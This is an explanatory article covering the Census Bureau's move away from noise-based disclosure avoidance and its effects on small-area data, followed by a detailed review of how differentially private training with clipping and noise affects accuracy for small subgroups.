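The ban covers much more than differential privacy. In *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, an account of a public session with Census Bureau leaders in August, Hart (2026) reports that the Bureau counts swapping as noise infusion, so it cannot return to the method it used in 2010. Synthetic data, in which a statistical model generates some of the answers, also counts as noise infusion when it is the final protection for a published file. Probabilistic rounding is still possible with case-by-case approval, but not for the 2030 census. It rounds a count of 4 to 10 40% of the time and to 0 otherwise, so the result is correct on average.

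The department bases its case on accuracy and trust. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, adding noise led to concerns that the statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. Officials at the August session argued that random changes are hard to explain to the public, whereas users can see a blank or a broad range and allow for it. This argument has some merit, because a health officer who calculates a death rate above 100% knows the population count is wrong, but a wrong rate that looks plausible gives no warning.

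This objection applies more strongly to swapping, whose errors the Bureau never published, than to differential privacy, where it publishes the amount of noise. It also concerns only the figures the Bureau releases, and a table can be perfectly accurate because it leaves out every village. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026) add in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* that the officials offered anecdotes but no research to show that the change would improve accuracy.

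### The brewery example

Critics argue that the order will bring less detail, weaker protection or both. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026), a post that six other researchers also signed, uses County Business Patterns, a Bureau series that counts firms and workers by industry and place, to illustrate the problem. Several signers helped develop differential privacy, so they have a stake in the dispute, but anyone can check their example.

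Nathan Goldschlag describes three cases. If a county has one brewery, publishing the number of brewery workers reveals that firm's size. If it has two, each owner can subtract their own staff from the total to learn the other's size. If it has more and the Census Bureau withholds the figure out of caution, someone thinking of opening a brewery there can't use it to judge the local market.

Dwork and the other signers add a case in which the Bureau coarsens its figures in good faith and still reveals what it is trying to protect. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The Bureau never publishes a figure for a single firm. Shareholders own the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler, and the other two firms are private. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the algebra.

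| Published total | Firms it covers | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Beer businesses in North Bend | North Bend brewery and bottler | 17 |
| Beer businesses in South Bend | South Bend brewery and bottler | 29 |
| Brewing in the county | Both breweries | 32 |
| Bottling in the county | Both bottlers | 14 |
| Publicly owned firms | North Bend brewery, South Bend bottler | 21 |

The town and industry totals alone do not determine how many workers each firm has. Moving one worker from the North Bend bottler to its brewery, and one from the South Bend brewery to its bottler, would leave all four of those totals unchanged, but it would change the ownership total. Adding the brewing total to the ownership total gives 53, which counts the North Bend brewery twice and the South Bend firms once each. Subtracting the South Bend total of 29 leaves 24, so the North Bend brewery has 12 workers. The bottler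 there must have 5, and the South Bend brewery and bottler have 20 and 9.

Noise would make this calculation unreliable. If the Bureau had published 30, 18 and 32 instead of 32, 21 and 29, the same steps would give 8 workers for the North Bend brewery, and nobody outside the Bureau could tell how far off that number was.

A careful official would probably notice the problem in a table this small and withhold the ownership total. Checking every combination is much harder in a census that publishes billions of figures. Hart reports that the Bureau has not changed how it interprets its confidentiality duties and that reconstructing individual answers remains unacceptable. If the Bureau keeps to that, it will have to merge or withhold more tables, and the order's main drawback will be less detailed data.

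Dwork and the other signers also call the order political. They quote a complaint by the Center for Renewing America, which Trump's budget director Russell Vought founded, that differential privacy makes it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship status from the census. The law already forbids publishing such facts about identifiable people. Even some critics of the 2020 method are deeply worried about the order, according to *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), a briefing from the Association of Public Data Users.

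### What has happened since

The order first disrupted the annual American Community Survey (ACS), the only source of local figures for most of its topics, such as income, education and housing costs. On August 4, the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it had not yet set a release date for the 2025 one-year estimates because it was looking for ways to publish them that complied with the order. In a September letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, urged the department to resolve the delay.

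The estimates came out on October 29 and were the first ACS figures under the new policy, according to CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). A schedule from the Delaware Office of State Planning Coordination (2025) lists September 11 for the previous year's release, so the delay was about seven weeks. It had little direct effect on the smallest communities because the main one-year tables cover only places with at least 65,000 people, and a supplemental set covers those with at least 20,000. These thresholds did not change from the year before.

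Villages and rural counties depend on the five-year estimates, which pool five years of survey answers. On December 4, the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working to release the 2021–2025 edition in January 2027. According to Jarosz and colleagues, the new rules will apply only to the last of those five years, and the Bureau expects to complete the transition by 2029. Any loss of detail for small places will therefore probably be gradual.

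The Bureau acknowledges in its explanation of the policy that coarsening and suppression can reduce the amount and detail of published data, especially for small areas and small population groups, where confidentiality risks are highest. It is looking for ways to meet those communities' needs, and its leaders have promised not to discontinue any data series because of the order. But a series can continue with fewer places or broader categories. APDU points out that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 residents, and that figures for single years of age, which schools use for planning, may be published only in groups of five or ten years. A school district that receives one number for all children aged 5 to 9 cannot tell how many will start next year. Swapping or TopDown would have given it a separate figure for each age, though it could only have estimated the size of the errors.

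Officials can apply for access to the detailed records in secure research centers. That takes staff and money, which small counties are the least likely to have.

The consequences for the 2030 census could be larger. The Bureau last published redistricting data without noise in 1980. Bureau officials reminded the August session that the 1980 file had less detail on race, no voting-age population, and block-level figures only in some areas. Lawyers in voting-rights cases use voting-age counts by race to show that a minority could form a majority in a district, so a return to the 1980 format would weaken the evidence for the groups that the noise was said to have harmed. Jarosz and colleagues also report that leaked planning documents cite the order as a reason not to ask about race, ethnicity or sexual orientation in the 2030 census. If that happened, the census would have no counts for small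 racial groups.

The Bureau plans to release trial data for 2030 in mid-2027. The data will include a simulated version of the unprotected census records, so outside researchers can measure how much small groups lose under coarsening and how much protection they gain.

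## What happened to small groups in the first experiments on private training?

The census shows how noise affects published counts. To see how private training affects models, several teams between 2019 and 2022 compared private models with non-private baselines, subgroup by subgroup. Their results established the claim that private training harms small groups most.

Later work has qualified that claim. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* reports that private image models have gaps between groups similar to those of non-private models with the same accuracy, according to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. But Demelius and colleagues note that most studies still report harm.

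### Faces, tweets, species and next words

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested private training on several tasks, four of which appear below. Omid Poursaeed ran their experiment on species.

| Task | Training data | ε | Effect of private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell gender from a photo of a face | 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces | 5.69 and 9.16 | Accuracy fell more for darker-skinned faces |
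| Tell whether a tweet is positive or negative | 60,000 tweets in Standard American English, 1,000 in African-American English | 3.87 and 8.99 | Almost no errors on Standard American English, a much larger drop on African-American English |
| Name the broad class of a plant or animal in a photo | 60,000 photos in eight classes, from 20,574 birds to 1,119 ray-finned fish | 4.67 | Nearly as good as the non-private model on large classes, much worse on small ones |
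| Predict the next word in a Reddit post | Posts by 80,000 users | Above 10 | Accuracy fell for users with 500 to 1,000 distinct words and rose for users with very few |

They gave exact accuracies by group only for another task, recognising handwritten digits, and showed the other results in charts without error bars. Error bars for the darker-skinned faces would have been wide, because the test set of 5,000 photos had the same 59-to-1 split as the training data and so contained only about 83 of them. If a model is right about 80% of the time, its measured accuracy on 83 photos can easily be 4 or 5 points off by chance. Most of the lighter-skinned and darker-skinned faces also came from different photo collections, so the small group may have differed from the large one in lighting or image quality as well as skin colour.

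A second face experiment avoided some of these problems. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained models to estimate age from 60,000 photos and measured accuracy on 72 combinations of age, gender and skin colour. The private model tended to do worse on the smaller combinations and lost the most accuracy where the non-private model already did poorly, which they summarized as "the poor get poorer". A reviewer of their paper objected that a scatter plot without a trend line or statistical test shows very little.

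In the tweet experiment, the private model still could not match the non-private one after two days of training, so the researchers made the task easier. They added a special emoji to 90% of the tweets, chosen according to each tweet's sentiment and dialect. A model could then get most answers right by learning what each emoji meant. The emoji for a positive tweet in African-American English appeared in only about 450 of 61,000 tweets. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether private training can pick up a rare but very reliable clue, and private training did this badly. It is weaker evidence about how private models handle the dialect itself.

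In the species experiment, a group's size did not fully predict how much accuracy it lost. Reptiles had relatively few photos, yet both models recognized them well. Private training took about four days, so the researchers tried several settings for a few iterations and then ran only one in full.

In the Reddit experiment, the non-private model and the two private ones all predicted about 18% of words correctly, but the private models used a smaller vocabulary. The paper's introduction says the harm fell on users with bigger vocabularies, but the detailed results show lower accuracy for users in the middle range and little change for those with the largest vocabularies. Users with tiny vocabularies gained because they mostly posted emojis and symbols, which the researchers had replaced with a single placeholder that is easy to predict. The formal privacy guarantee was also very weak, because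 the noise multiplier was about 0.01 by the paper's formula, compared with 0.8 in the digits experiment.

### Changing one setting at a time

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used the digit models to test which settings mattered, because those models train quickly. Private training had cut accuracy on the "8", which had 500 training examples, from 97% to 77%. Clipping without noise gave 93%, and so did noise without clipping. If the two losses had added up, accuracy with both would have been 89%, 12 points higher than it was.

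*Author Response for Submission 8969*, their reply to the reviewers, states that clipping alone only slows learning, much as a lower learning rate would, and that common and rare classes then reach the same accuracy. The published figure of 93% with clipping alone is 4 points below that of the model without clipping. The statement and the figure could both be true if longer training would have closed the gap, but they published no results from a longer run with clipping alone.

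They also varied the other settings:

- **Noise.** At ε = 3.87, 6.23 and about 9, the gap between "8" and a well-represented digit, "2", was at least 20 points. Without privacy it was under 3.
- **Batch size.** Larger batches narrowed the gap but used more of the privacy budget. Doubling the batch from 256 to 512 examples raised ε from 6.23 to 9.16.
- **Length of training.** Going from 60 passes through the data to 300 raised ε from 6.23 to 14.4, and the private model still did not catch up with the non-private one.
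- **Group size.** Accuracy on "8" depended on the number of examples in both kinds of model. With only 50 examples, the private model could not learn the digit at any ε below 10.

They had picked "8" because the non-private model missed it more often than any other digit, and a reviewer pointed out that it might simply be harder to learn. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (Xu, Du and Wu, 2020) supplies the missing comparison, which clearly shows that scarcity caused the extra loss. With all 5,851 examples of "8" in the training data, private training lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on "8" and 8.5 points on "2". With 500 examples of "8", it lowered accuracy by 68.1 points on "8" and 7.1 points on "2".

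The size of that loss is less certain. Xu and colleagues' private model recognized only 25% of the "8"s, while Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's recognized 77%. Both teams used the same noise multiplier, clipping norm, batch size and number of passes. The clearest difference in their reported settings is the learning rate, 0.01 for Xu and colleagues and 0.05 for Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, who chose the value that worked best for the private model. When Xu and colleagues raised the clipping norm from 1 to 5, which does not change ε, the loss on "8" shrank from 68.1 points to 11.0 and the loss on "2" from 7.1 to 1.5. The loss was larger for the rare digit in every one of these runs.

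According to the author response, the results apply to DP-SGD and not necessarily to differential privacy in general. *DP-SGD vs PATE* (2021) supports this caution. PATE trains many separate models on different parts of the private data and adds noise to their votes. On handwritten digits and photographed house numbers, PATE was much more accurate than DP-SGD for under-represented classes.

### Slight imbalance and loose budgets

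The groups in the 2019 experiments were often very small, and ε was mostly between 3 and 10. *Neither Private Nor Fair* (Farrand, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2020) tested milder cases. The researchers trained a model to detect smiles in 30,000 photos of celebrities, half of them smiling. Men made up 30%, 20%, 10%, 1% or 0.1% of the photos, and women the rest. The researchers used three budgets, ε = 1.15, 4.98 and 16.2. The loosest exceeds 10, the limit that the Google guide calls reasonable.

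When men made up 30% of the photos, private training widened the accuracy gap between women and men by 5.1 points at ε = 16.2 and 5.2 points at ε = 4.98. When they made up 0.1%, or 30 photos, the gap reached 19 and 52 points, respectively. Farrand and colleagues conclude that even small imbalances and loose privacy guarantees can lead to unequal losses in accuracy.

Their data support the point about loose guarantees better than the one about imbalance. They report that the gap barely changed as the share of men fell from 30% to 1%, and grew sharply only at 0.1%. If scarcity had caused the 5-point gap, the gap should have grown much earlier. Men's smiles may have been harder to detect in these photos, or the model may have started with a bias from its earlier training on ImageNet, a large public photo collection. The researchers never trained a model with equal numbers of men and women or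 with a majority of men, so their experiments can't show whether the gap came from group size or from one of these other causes.

The strictest budget, ε = 1.15, usually produced a gap close to that of the non-private model, but this model performed poorly for everyone. With 10% men in the data, its overall accuracy was 71%, compared with 92% without privacy, so a developer who looked only at the gap would prefer the least accurate model. Farrand and colleagues explain that heavy noise can make a model so close to random that its errors even out.

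### When the larger group loses more

Xu and colleagues tested the role of group size more directly with census data on individuals. They trained logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs, to predict income. The US data, called Adult, contain about twice as many men as women, and the Dutch data contain nearly equal numbers. They also made a balanced version of Adult and an unbalanced version of the Dutch data. The losses below are in percentage points of accuracy.

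| Data | Men | Women | ε | Loss for men | Loss for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, original | 30,527 | 14,695 | 3.1 | 7.4 | 2.8 |
| Adult, balanced | 14,000 | 14,000 | 3.99 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| Dutch, original | 30,273 | 30,147 | 2.66 | 15.3 | 4.7 |
| Dutch, unbalanced | 30,000 | 10,000 | 3.29 | 8.6 | 24.0 |

In the original Adult data, men were the larger group and lost more than twice as much accuracy as women. They also lost more when the groups were equal in size. In the original Dutch data, the non-private model was more accurate for men (80.1%) than for women (77.4%), but the private model was less accurate for men (64.8%) than for women (72.8%). Groups with lower accuracy in the non-private model therefore don't always lose the most.

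The last row shows that size still matters. When the researchers removed about two thirds of the Dutch women, women's accuracy loss rose from 4.7 points to 24.0, and women now lost more than men. A group can lose accuracy because it is small or because its data are harder for the model to fit, and either factor can outweigh the other. Xu and colleagues trace both to the size of the group's gradients, which determines how much clipping removes. A developer therefore cannot identify the group at risk from a table of group sizes.

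### Hospital records and X-rays

Medicine is a natural use for private training, because hospital records are sensitive and many conditions are rare. In *Chasing Your Long Tails*, Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020) trained models on the records of 21,877 intensive-care patients and on 112,120 chest X-rays. They compared non-private training with two levels of private training. The stricter level used a clipping norm of 1 and a noise multiplier of 1, which gave ε between 0.8 and 3.6 for the tasks in the table. The looser level used a clipping norm of 5 and a noise multiplier of 0.1, which gave ε above 150,000 and so no meaningful formal protection. The table gives AUC, for which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

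| Task | Model | No privacy | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Death in intensive care | Neural network | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Stay longer than three days | Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Stay longer than three days | Neural network | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 14 diseases in chest X-rays (average) | Neural network | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

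The losses were larger for rare outcomes. Fewer than one patient in ten died, while about half stayed longer than three days. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that DP-SGD discards information about unusual patients and is not ready for routine use in health care.

The X-ray result is weaker evidence for that conclusion. The model did no better than guessing even in the loose setting, which used ten times less noise relative to the clipping norm. That setting gave practically no privacy guarantee, so the guarantee is unlikely to explain the failure. The researchers had taken the X-ray training settings from an earlier study of non-private models, and those settings may not have suited training with clipped gradients.

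Accuracy gaps did not widen between white and Black patients, or between men and women on the X-rays. Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute this to the large overall loss of accuracy. In the strict setting, the logistic regression for deaths had a gap of exactly zero in the share of patients it flagged, the share of deaths it caught and the share of survivors it classified correctly. A model that predicted survival for every patient would have the same zero gaps, which suggests that this one may have done so.

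They therefore looked for harm using influence functions instead, which estimate how the model's error on one test patient would change if a certain training patient counted for slightly more. Adding up these effects over a group gives the influence of that group's data, and a positive total means the data helped. The method is valid only for the logistic regression, so the results cover one model and one task, predicting death.

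The researchers classified Black patients' data as the most helpful to Black test patients when models were trained without privacy, but white patients' data as the most helpful under strict privacy. The average influence of Black patients' data on Black test patients fell from 0.44 to 0.12. The average helpful influence on predictions of data from patients who died, the rare outcome, fell from 2.28 to 0.04. Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that models dominated by white patients' data could repeat an old problem in medicine, where doctors have often based treatment on studies of white men.

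The averages are uncertain, however. The influence of Black patients' data averaged 0.44 without privacy, varying by 2.19, and 0.12 with privacy, varying by 1.45. The average influence of white patients' data on Black test patients fell further, from 0.48 to −0.40, so it became harmful on average. Black patients made up only about 8% of the records, and a group's total influence depends partly on its size. The result shows that private training changes whose data shape the predictions, but not that Black patients received less accurate predictions than white patients.

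### What these experiments have in common

All the models were small. The largest, used for the species photos, had 27 million parameters, about a fortieth of VaultGemma's one billion. Most training batches had between 32 and 256 examples, which is small for private training.

The face, species, smile and X-ray models were pretrained on ImageNet, and the tweet model started with ready-made word representations. Only the models for digits, income, hospital records and Reddit posts were trained from scratch.

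The researchers also chose their settings in different ways. According to Demelius and colleagues, it is common to reuse settings from non-private models. Suriyakumar and colleagues did this for the X-rays, and Xu and colleagues used the same learning settings for private and non-private training. Farrand and colleagues instead searched for good settings, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tuned the learning rate of their digit model for private training. Poor tuning may explain some of the largest losses, but probably not all of them.

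These experiments could not show whether larger models, bigger batches and more careful tuning would remove the gap. Except on the Reddit task, they also did not compare a private model with a non-private one of the same overall accuracy. Less accurate models often do worst on rare cases, whatever made them less accurate, so most of these results cannot separate the effect of privacy from the effect of lower overall accuracy.

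## Why would clipping and noise cost a small group more?

In the 2019 digit experiments, clipping and noise each reduced accuracy on the rare "8" modestly, but together they reduced it much more. Much of this pattern follows from how a single training step works. Clipping shrinks the large gradients that a rare group tends to produce, which biases training towards examples the model already handles well. Noise then hides more of the rare group's remaining signal than of a larger group's, because the rare group contributes so little to each batch.

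### Clipping can reverse an update

Suppose a model has one parameter and a batch has 100 examples. Each of the 90 majority examples has a gradient of +0.5, so lowering the parameter would reduce its loss. Each of the 10 minority examples has a gradient of −5, so raising the parameter would reduce its loss. Without clipping, the gradients sum to 90 × 0.5 − 10 × 5 = −5. Training moves the parameter against the gradient, so the parameter rises and the batch's total loss falls.

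With a clipping norm of 1, the majority gradients stay at +0.5 and the minority gradients shrink to −1. The sum becomes 45 − 10 = +35. The parameter now falls, and the update is seven times as large as before.

A bigger batch would not fix this. With 900 majority and 100 minority examples, the clipped sum would be +350 instead of −50. The error has the same direction every time, so it does not average out as noise does. Raising the clipping norm C helps, but the sum keeps the wrong sign until C passes 4.5. The noise has scale σC, so by then it is 4.5 times as large as at C = 1. Choosing C therefore means trading bias against noise, and the choice does not affect the privacy budget. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, raising C from 1 to 5 removed most of the accuracy loss on the rare digit, so bias was probably the larger problem there.

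### Why poorly learned examples have long gradients

The update reverses in this example only because the minority gradients are so long. Tran and colleagues show why minority gradients are often long. In a single-layer classifier, an example's gradient is the prediction error multiplied by the input. If a yes/no classifier gives the correct answer a probability of 95% on an input of length 10, the error is 0.05 and the gradient has length 0.5. If it gives the correct answer a probability of 10% on another input of the same length, the error is 0.9 and the gradient has length 9. Clipping at 1 leaves the first gradient unchanged and cuts the second to a ninth of its length.

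A model sees few examples of a rare group, so it usually learns that group later and makes larger errors on it until then. But the size of a gradient also depends on the input, so a group with unusually large input values has large gradients even when the model predicts its members as well as anyone else. This is one way a majority can lose more than a minority, as men did in the US income data.

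Clipping can prolong its own effect on a group with long gradients. It slows the group's learning, so the group's errors stay large, its gradients stay long, and clipping keeps shortening them. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured this on the digits. Without clipping or noise, the average gradient of the rare "8" started at a length of 12, compared with less than 3 for the common digits, and after ten passes through the data all of these lengths were below 1. With clipping, the average gradient of the "8" started at 116 and took 50 passes to fall below 20.

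Clipping can also change where training ends up, even without noise. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (Zhao, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a toy problem of estimating the mean of a dataset. In the dataset, 60% of the points lie near 0 and 40% near 1, so the correct estimate is 0.4. Each point's gradient is the distance between the estimate and that point. The clipping norm adapts during training, shrinking whenever fewer than half of the gradients exceed it. Once the estimate gets close to 0, the majority's gradients are tiny and only the minority's 40% exceed the norm. The norm therefore keeps shrinking until every minority gradient is clipped to the same tiny size. The estimate ends at 0, which Zhao and colleagues liken to a majority vote.

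A fixed clipping norm causes a milder form of the same error. With C = 0.3, the estimate settles at 0.2, half the true mean, because that is where the 60 majority gradients balance the 40 clipped minority gradients (60 × 0.2 = 40 × 0.3). Any C of at least 0.6 gives the true mean.

Whether clipping only slows learning, as the reply to the reviewers of the 2019 study maintained, depends partly on whether the model can fit both groups. A model that learns only a single number cannot, so some gradients always stay above the clipping threshold C and clipping changes the result. A network with enough parameters may fit both groups, in which case every gradient eventually falls below C and clipping only delays the rare group. But every step uses up privacy budget, so a private model may have to stop training before the rare group catches up.

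### What noise does to a rare group

If a group makes up a share p of a batch of B examples, its gradients, clipped to norm C, can add at most pBC to the sum in any direction. They reach that limit only if they all have length C and point the same way. The noise in that direction has standard deviation σC, so the ratio of signal to noise is at most pB/σ, which doesn't depend on C.

With a batch size of B = 1,000 and a noise multiplier of σ = 1, the signal-to-noise ratio is at most 10 for a group that makes up 1% of the data and 1 for a group that makes up 0.1%. The majority's ratio can be close to 1,000. About 37% of random batches contain no member of the 0.1% group.

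If a group's gradient stays the same over T steps, its contributions add up to T times that of one step. The noise is drawn afresh at each step and partly cancels, so it grows only by a factor of √T. The ratio of the group's contribution to the noise therefore grows by a factor of √T. The table gives the upper limit of this ratio for B = 1,000 and σ = 1.

| Group's share of the data | Expected members per batch | After 1 step | After 100 steps | After 10,000 steps |
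|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

The gain from longer training in the table comes with a greater privacy loss, because σ is held fixed. To train four times as long on the same privacy budget, a developer must roughly double σ, which cancels the gain. ε is roughly proportional to (B/N)·√T/σ, where N is the size of the dataset. Substituting this into the ratio leaves a quantity proportional to ε times pN, the number of group members in the data. At a given ε, this rough rule gives a group of 1,000 people the same signal relative to the noise whether it makes up 1% of 100,000 records or 0.1% of a million. The rule fails when σ is well below 1, because the privacy loss then grows much faster.

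These limits may also explain why clipping and noise together did more damage to the "8" than the sum of their separate effects. A batch of 256 contained about 2.3 examples of the "8", and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.8. At the start of training, their unclipped gradients, of length 12, would have added about 28 to the sum, or 35 times the noise. Clipped to length 1, they could add at most 2.3, or about three times the noise. Each common digit had about 28 examples per batch, so its clipped gradients could still total 35 times the noise.

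### Splitting the extra loss into two terms

Tran and colleagues combine the effects of clipping and noise in one formula, which approximates the extra loss a group suffers in a single private step. In it, g_a is the average gradient of group a, g_D is the average gradient of the whole dataset, and ḡ_D is that average after clipping. For a batch, the average gradients before and after clipping are g_B and ḡ_B. The learning rate is η. H_a is the curvature of group a's loss, a table of second derivatives that describes how fast the group's gradient changes as the parameters move.

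1. If the parameters move by a small amount Δ, group a's loss changes by about g_a·Δ + ½ΔᵀH_aΔ. This is the standard second-order (Taylor) approximation.
2. An ordinary training step has Δ = −ηg_B. A private step has Δ = −η(ḡ_B + ψ), where ψ is the noise.
3. Insert both into the approximation, average over the random batches and the noise, and subtract the ordinary result from the private one.

What remains is a clipping term and a noise term:

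Clipping: η·g_a·(g_D − ḡ_D) + (η²/2)·(E[ḡ_BᵀH_aḡ_B] − E[g_BᵀH_ag_B])

Noise: (η²/2)·Tr(H_a)·C²σ²

The noise averages to zero, so its product with g_a does too, but its square has a positive average, which leaves a term in Tr(H_a). This is the trace of H_a, the sum of the curvature over all the parameters.

The noise term does not match the training procedure that the paper describes. The proof in an earlier version, *Differentially Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens* (2021), gives the noise on the averaged gradient a standard deviation of σC. The algorithm in the same paper adds noise of that size to the sum and then divides by the batch size |B|, as DP-SGD normally does. The noise on the average is therefore σC/|B|, and the term should read

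(η²/2)·Tr(H_a)·C²σ²/|B|²

If σ is the noise multiplier, the published noise term is 65,536 times too large for a batch of 256. This error changes the balance between noise and clipping, but not the ranking of groups by noise harm, because the factor is the same for every group.

In the one-parameter example, suppose the 100 examples are the whole dataset, η = 0.1, σ = 1 and the curvature is 1 for both groups. The average gradient is −0.05 before clipping and +0.35 after it. Compared with an unclipped step, clipping raises the minority's loss by 0.1 × (−5) × (−0.40) = 0.2 and lowers the majority's by 0.02, ignoring a second-order term of 0.0006 for each group. The corrected noise term adds only 0.0000005 to each group's loss, while the published one would add 0.005. Noise matters more in large models because the trace sums over every parameter. With a million parameters of the same curvature,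 the corrected noise term would be 0.5, which is larger than the clipping term.

Curvature also differs between groups. For the single-layer classifier, it is proportional to the squared length of the input and to 1 minus the sum of the squared predicted probabilities. The second factor is 0.5 for a 50–50 prediction and 0.095 for a 95–5 prediction, so a small random shift in the parameters raises the loss about five times as much on an example the model is undecided about as on one it is sure of. This factor does not depend on which answer is correct. Noise therefore does the most damage to examples near the boundary between two answers, unlike clipping, which most affects examples the model gets badly wrong.

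A group's size does not appear in the noise term, and Tran and colleagues report that it was not a main factor in their experiments. This is compatible with the signal-to-noise calculation, because the formula containing the noise term only compares a private step with an ordinary one from the same starting point. Size has its effect over thousands of steps, as a rare group's learning falls behind, and the formula does not track this. The experiment in which Xu and colleagues removed two thirds of the Dutch women suggests that this effect can be large.

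Tran and colleagues also derive a condition under which clipping must harm one group more than another. It assumes that the loss is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped), which is not true of neural networks. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and very strict for small groups. In the one-parameter example, the published condition requires minority gradients longer than about 730, and the earlier version requires about 38. The actual gradients have length 5, so they meet neither condition, even though clipping causes harm by reversing the update.

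### Changed direction or changed length

Esipova and colleagues start from the same formula but argue that the main cause of disparate impact is gradient misalignment, not the length of a group's gradients. Clipping changes both the length and direction of the batch gradient. If only the length changes, training still moves the right way, and a different learning rate can compensate. Gradient misalignment is the change in direction, which moves the model in a different direction from the unclipped gradient.

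Clipping can change the direction of a training step as well as its length. Suppose a model has two parameters, and each of 90 majority examples has the gradient (0.5, 0) while each of 10 minority examples has (0, −5). The gradients sum to (45, −50), which has a length of 67. Clipping each gradient to a length of at most 1 changes the sum to (45, −10), which has a length of 46. Raising the learning rate by 46% would restore the length, but the direction would still be off by about 35 degrees. The step in the second parameter, the only one that matters to the minority here, would be 15 instead of 50.

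Esipova and colleagues tested the two errors separately on handwritten digits, again with few examples of "8" and no noise. In one run, each step had the correct direction but the length of the clipped gradient. In the other, each step had the correct length but the direction of the clipped gradient.

| Error in each step | Accuracy on "2" | Accuracy on "8" |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 99.0% | 93.5% |
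| Direction only | 96.8% | 84.1% |

Changing the gradient's direction did more harm than changing its length, and most of that harm fell on the rare digit. The size of the harm is less clear, because the paper reports no run without either error alongside these two. In its main comparison, the non-private model reached 84.3% on "8", almost the same as the run with the wrong direction, while full DP-SGD reached only 26.3%. The test therefore does not show that the wrong direction accounts for most of the loss in private training.

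Esipova and colleagues' condition for unequal harm compares how well each group's gradient lines up with the batch gradient before and after clipping. In the two-parameter example, the cosine of the angle between the minority's gradient and the batch gradient (1 means perfect alignment) falls from 0.74 to 0.22, while the majority's rises from 0.67 to 0.98. Their condition is met by a wide margin, although Tran and colleagues' condition is still not met for gradients of length 5. Esipova and colleagues found the same contrast on the US income data. Tran and colleagues' bound was negative at every step, so it missed a harm that did occur, while Esipova and colleagues' bound stayed close to the measured gap. Esipova and colleagues' proof also assumes a convex loss.

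Tran and colleagues argue that large gradients are themselves the main source of harm from clipping, while Esipova and colleagues argue that they matter only if clipping also turns the training step away from the direction that would help the group. If clipping shrank every gradient in a batch by the same factor, the step would keep its direction and a group with large gradients would lose nothing extra. Some methods for narrowing the gap use this idea.

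They also disagree about noise. Esipova and colleagues argue that noise errors add no bias and tend to cancel over training. The errors do tend to cancel in the parameters, but they still raise the loss. Suppose the loss is ½x² and noise moves x from its best value of 0 to +1 or −1 equally often. Then x is still 0 on average, but the loss is 0.5 in both cases. The noise term of Tran and colleagues measures this increase in loss.

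Neither account shows how much of the final harm comes from each cause. Both formulas describe a single training step, and Esipova and colleagues point out that the steps do not add up to the finished model's excessive risk. They also acknowledge that their split between direction and length is not unique, because shortening a gradient and then turning it gives different shares from turning it first. In the version they chose, the direction term also contains some error in length.

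### A theory for two-layer networks

These formulas either describe one training step or assume a convex loss. In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, Xu and Chen (2026) analyse whole training runs of a small neural network, whose loss is not convex. They conclude that unequal harm comes from feature disparity, gradient clipping and data imbalance.

Their data are artificial. Each input has two patches, one with a feature that reveals the class and one with random background. Each class has a common feature and a rare one. The network has one layer of trainable filters and a fixed output layer. For a group with feature strength ‖u‖ and share p of the data, the part of the error bound that comes from privacy is proportional to

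1 / (p · Λ · F)

Here F is the feature-to-noise ratio, ‖u‖/σ_n, where σ_n is the standard deviation of the noise on the averaged gradient. Λ is the clipping factor, C/(‖u‖ + b), where b measures the strength of the background. A weak feature lowers F, long gradients lower Λ, and scarcity lowers p, and each of these changes raises the bound.

The three sources are not independent. In DP-SGD, σ_n equals σC/B, so the clipping norm cancels, leaving σ/(pB) multiplied by (‖u‖ + b)/‖u‖. The first factor is the inverse of the signal-to-noise limit from the batch calculation, and the second measures how much the background obscures the group's feature. If the background is negligible, the strength of the feature also cancels, because a stronger feature produces longer gradients and clipping removes that advantage.

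The theory needs several assumptions:

- The features of different groups are at right angles to one another, so learning one neither helps nor hinders another.
- Every feature is much stronger than the background noise, and the background noise is at least as strong as the privacy noise.
- Each batch contains at least a fixed fraction of the training data.
- The learning rate is small.
- The model never fits any test example perfectly.

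The right-angle assumption excludes the conflict over a shared parameter that the clipping example depends on. The assumption about strong features excludes groups whose signal is too faint to learn. The result is mainly an upper limit on the error. Xu and Chen also prove a lower limit on the expected loss, and both limits rise as the feature-to-noise ratio falls, but two groups with different limits can still have the same loss.

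Their experiments are consistent with the theory but do not isolate the effect of privacy. They trained a digit recognizer at ε = 3 with 3,000 examples of every digit except "5". Accuracy on "5" was 97% with 3,000 examples of it, 93% with 500 and 71% with 100. They also weakened the features by adding a blank border around the images and shrinking them to the original size. At a padding ratio of 75%, accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 86%. Neither comparison includes a non-private model, which would probably also do worse with fewer or smaller digits.

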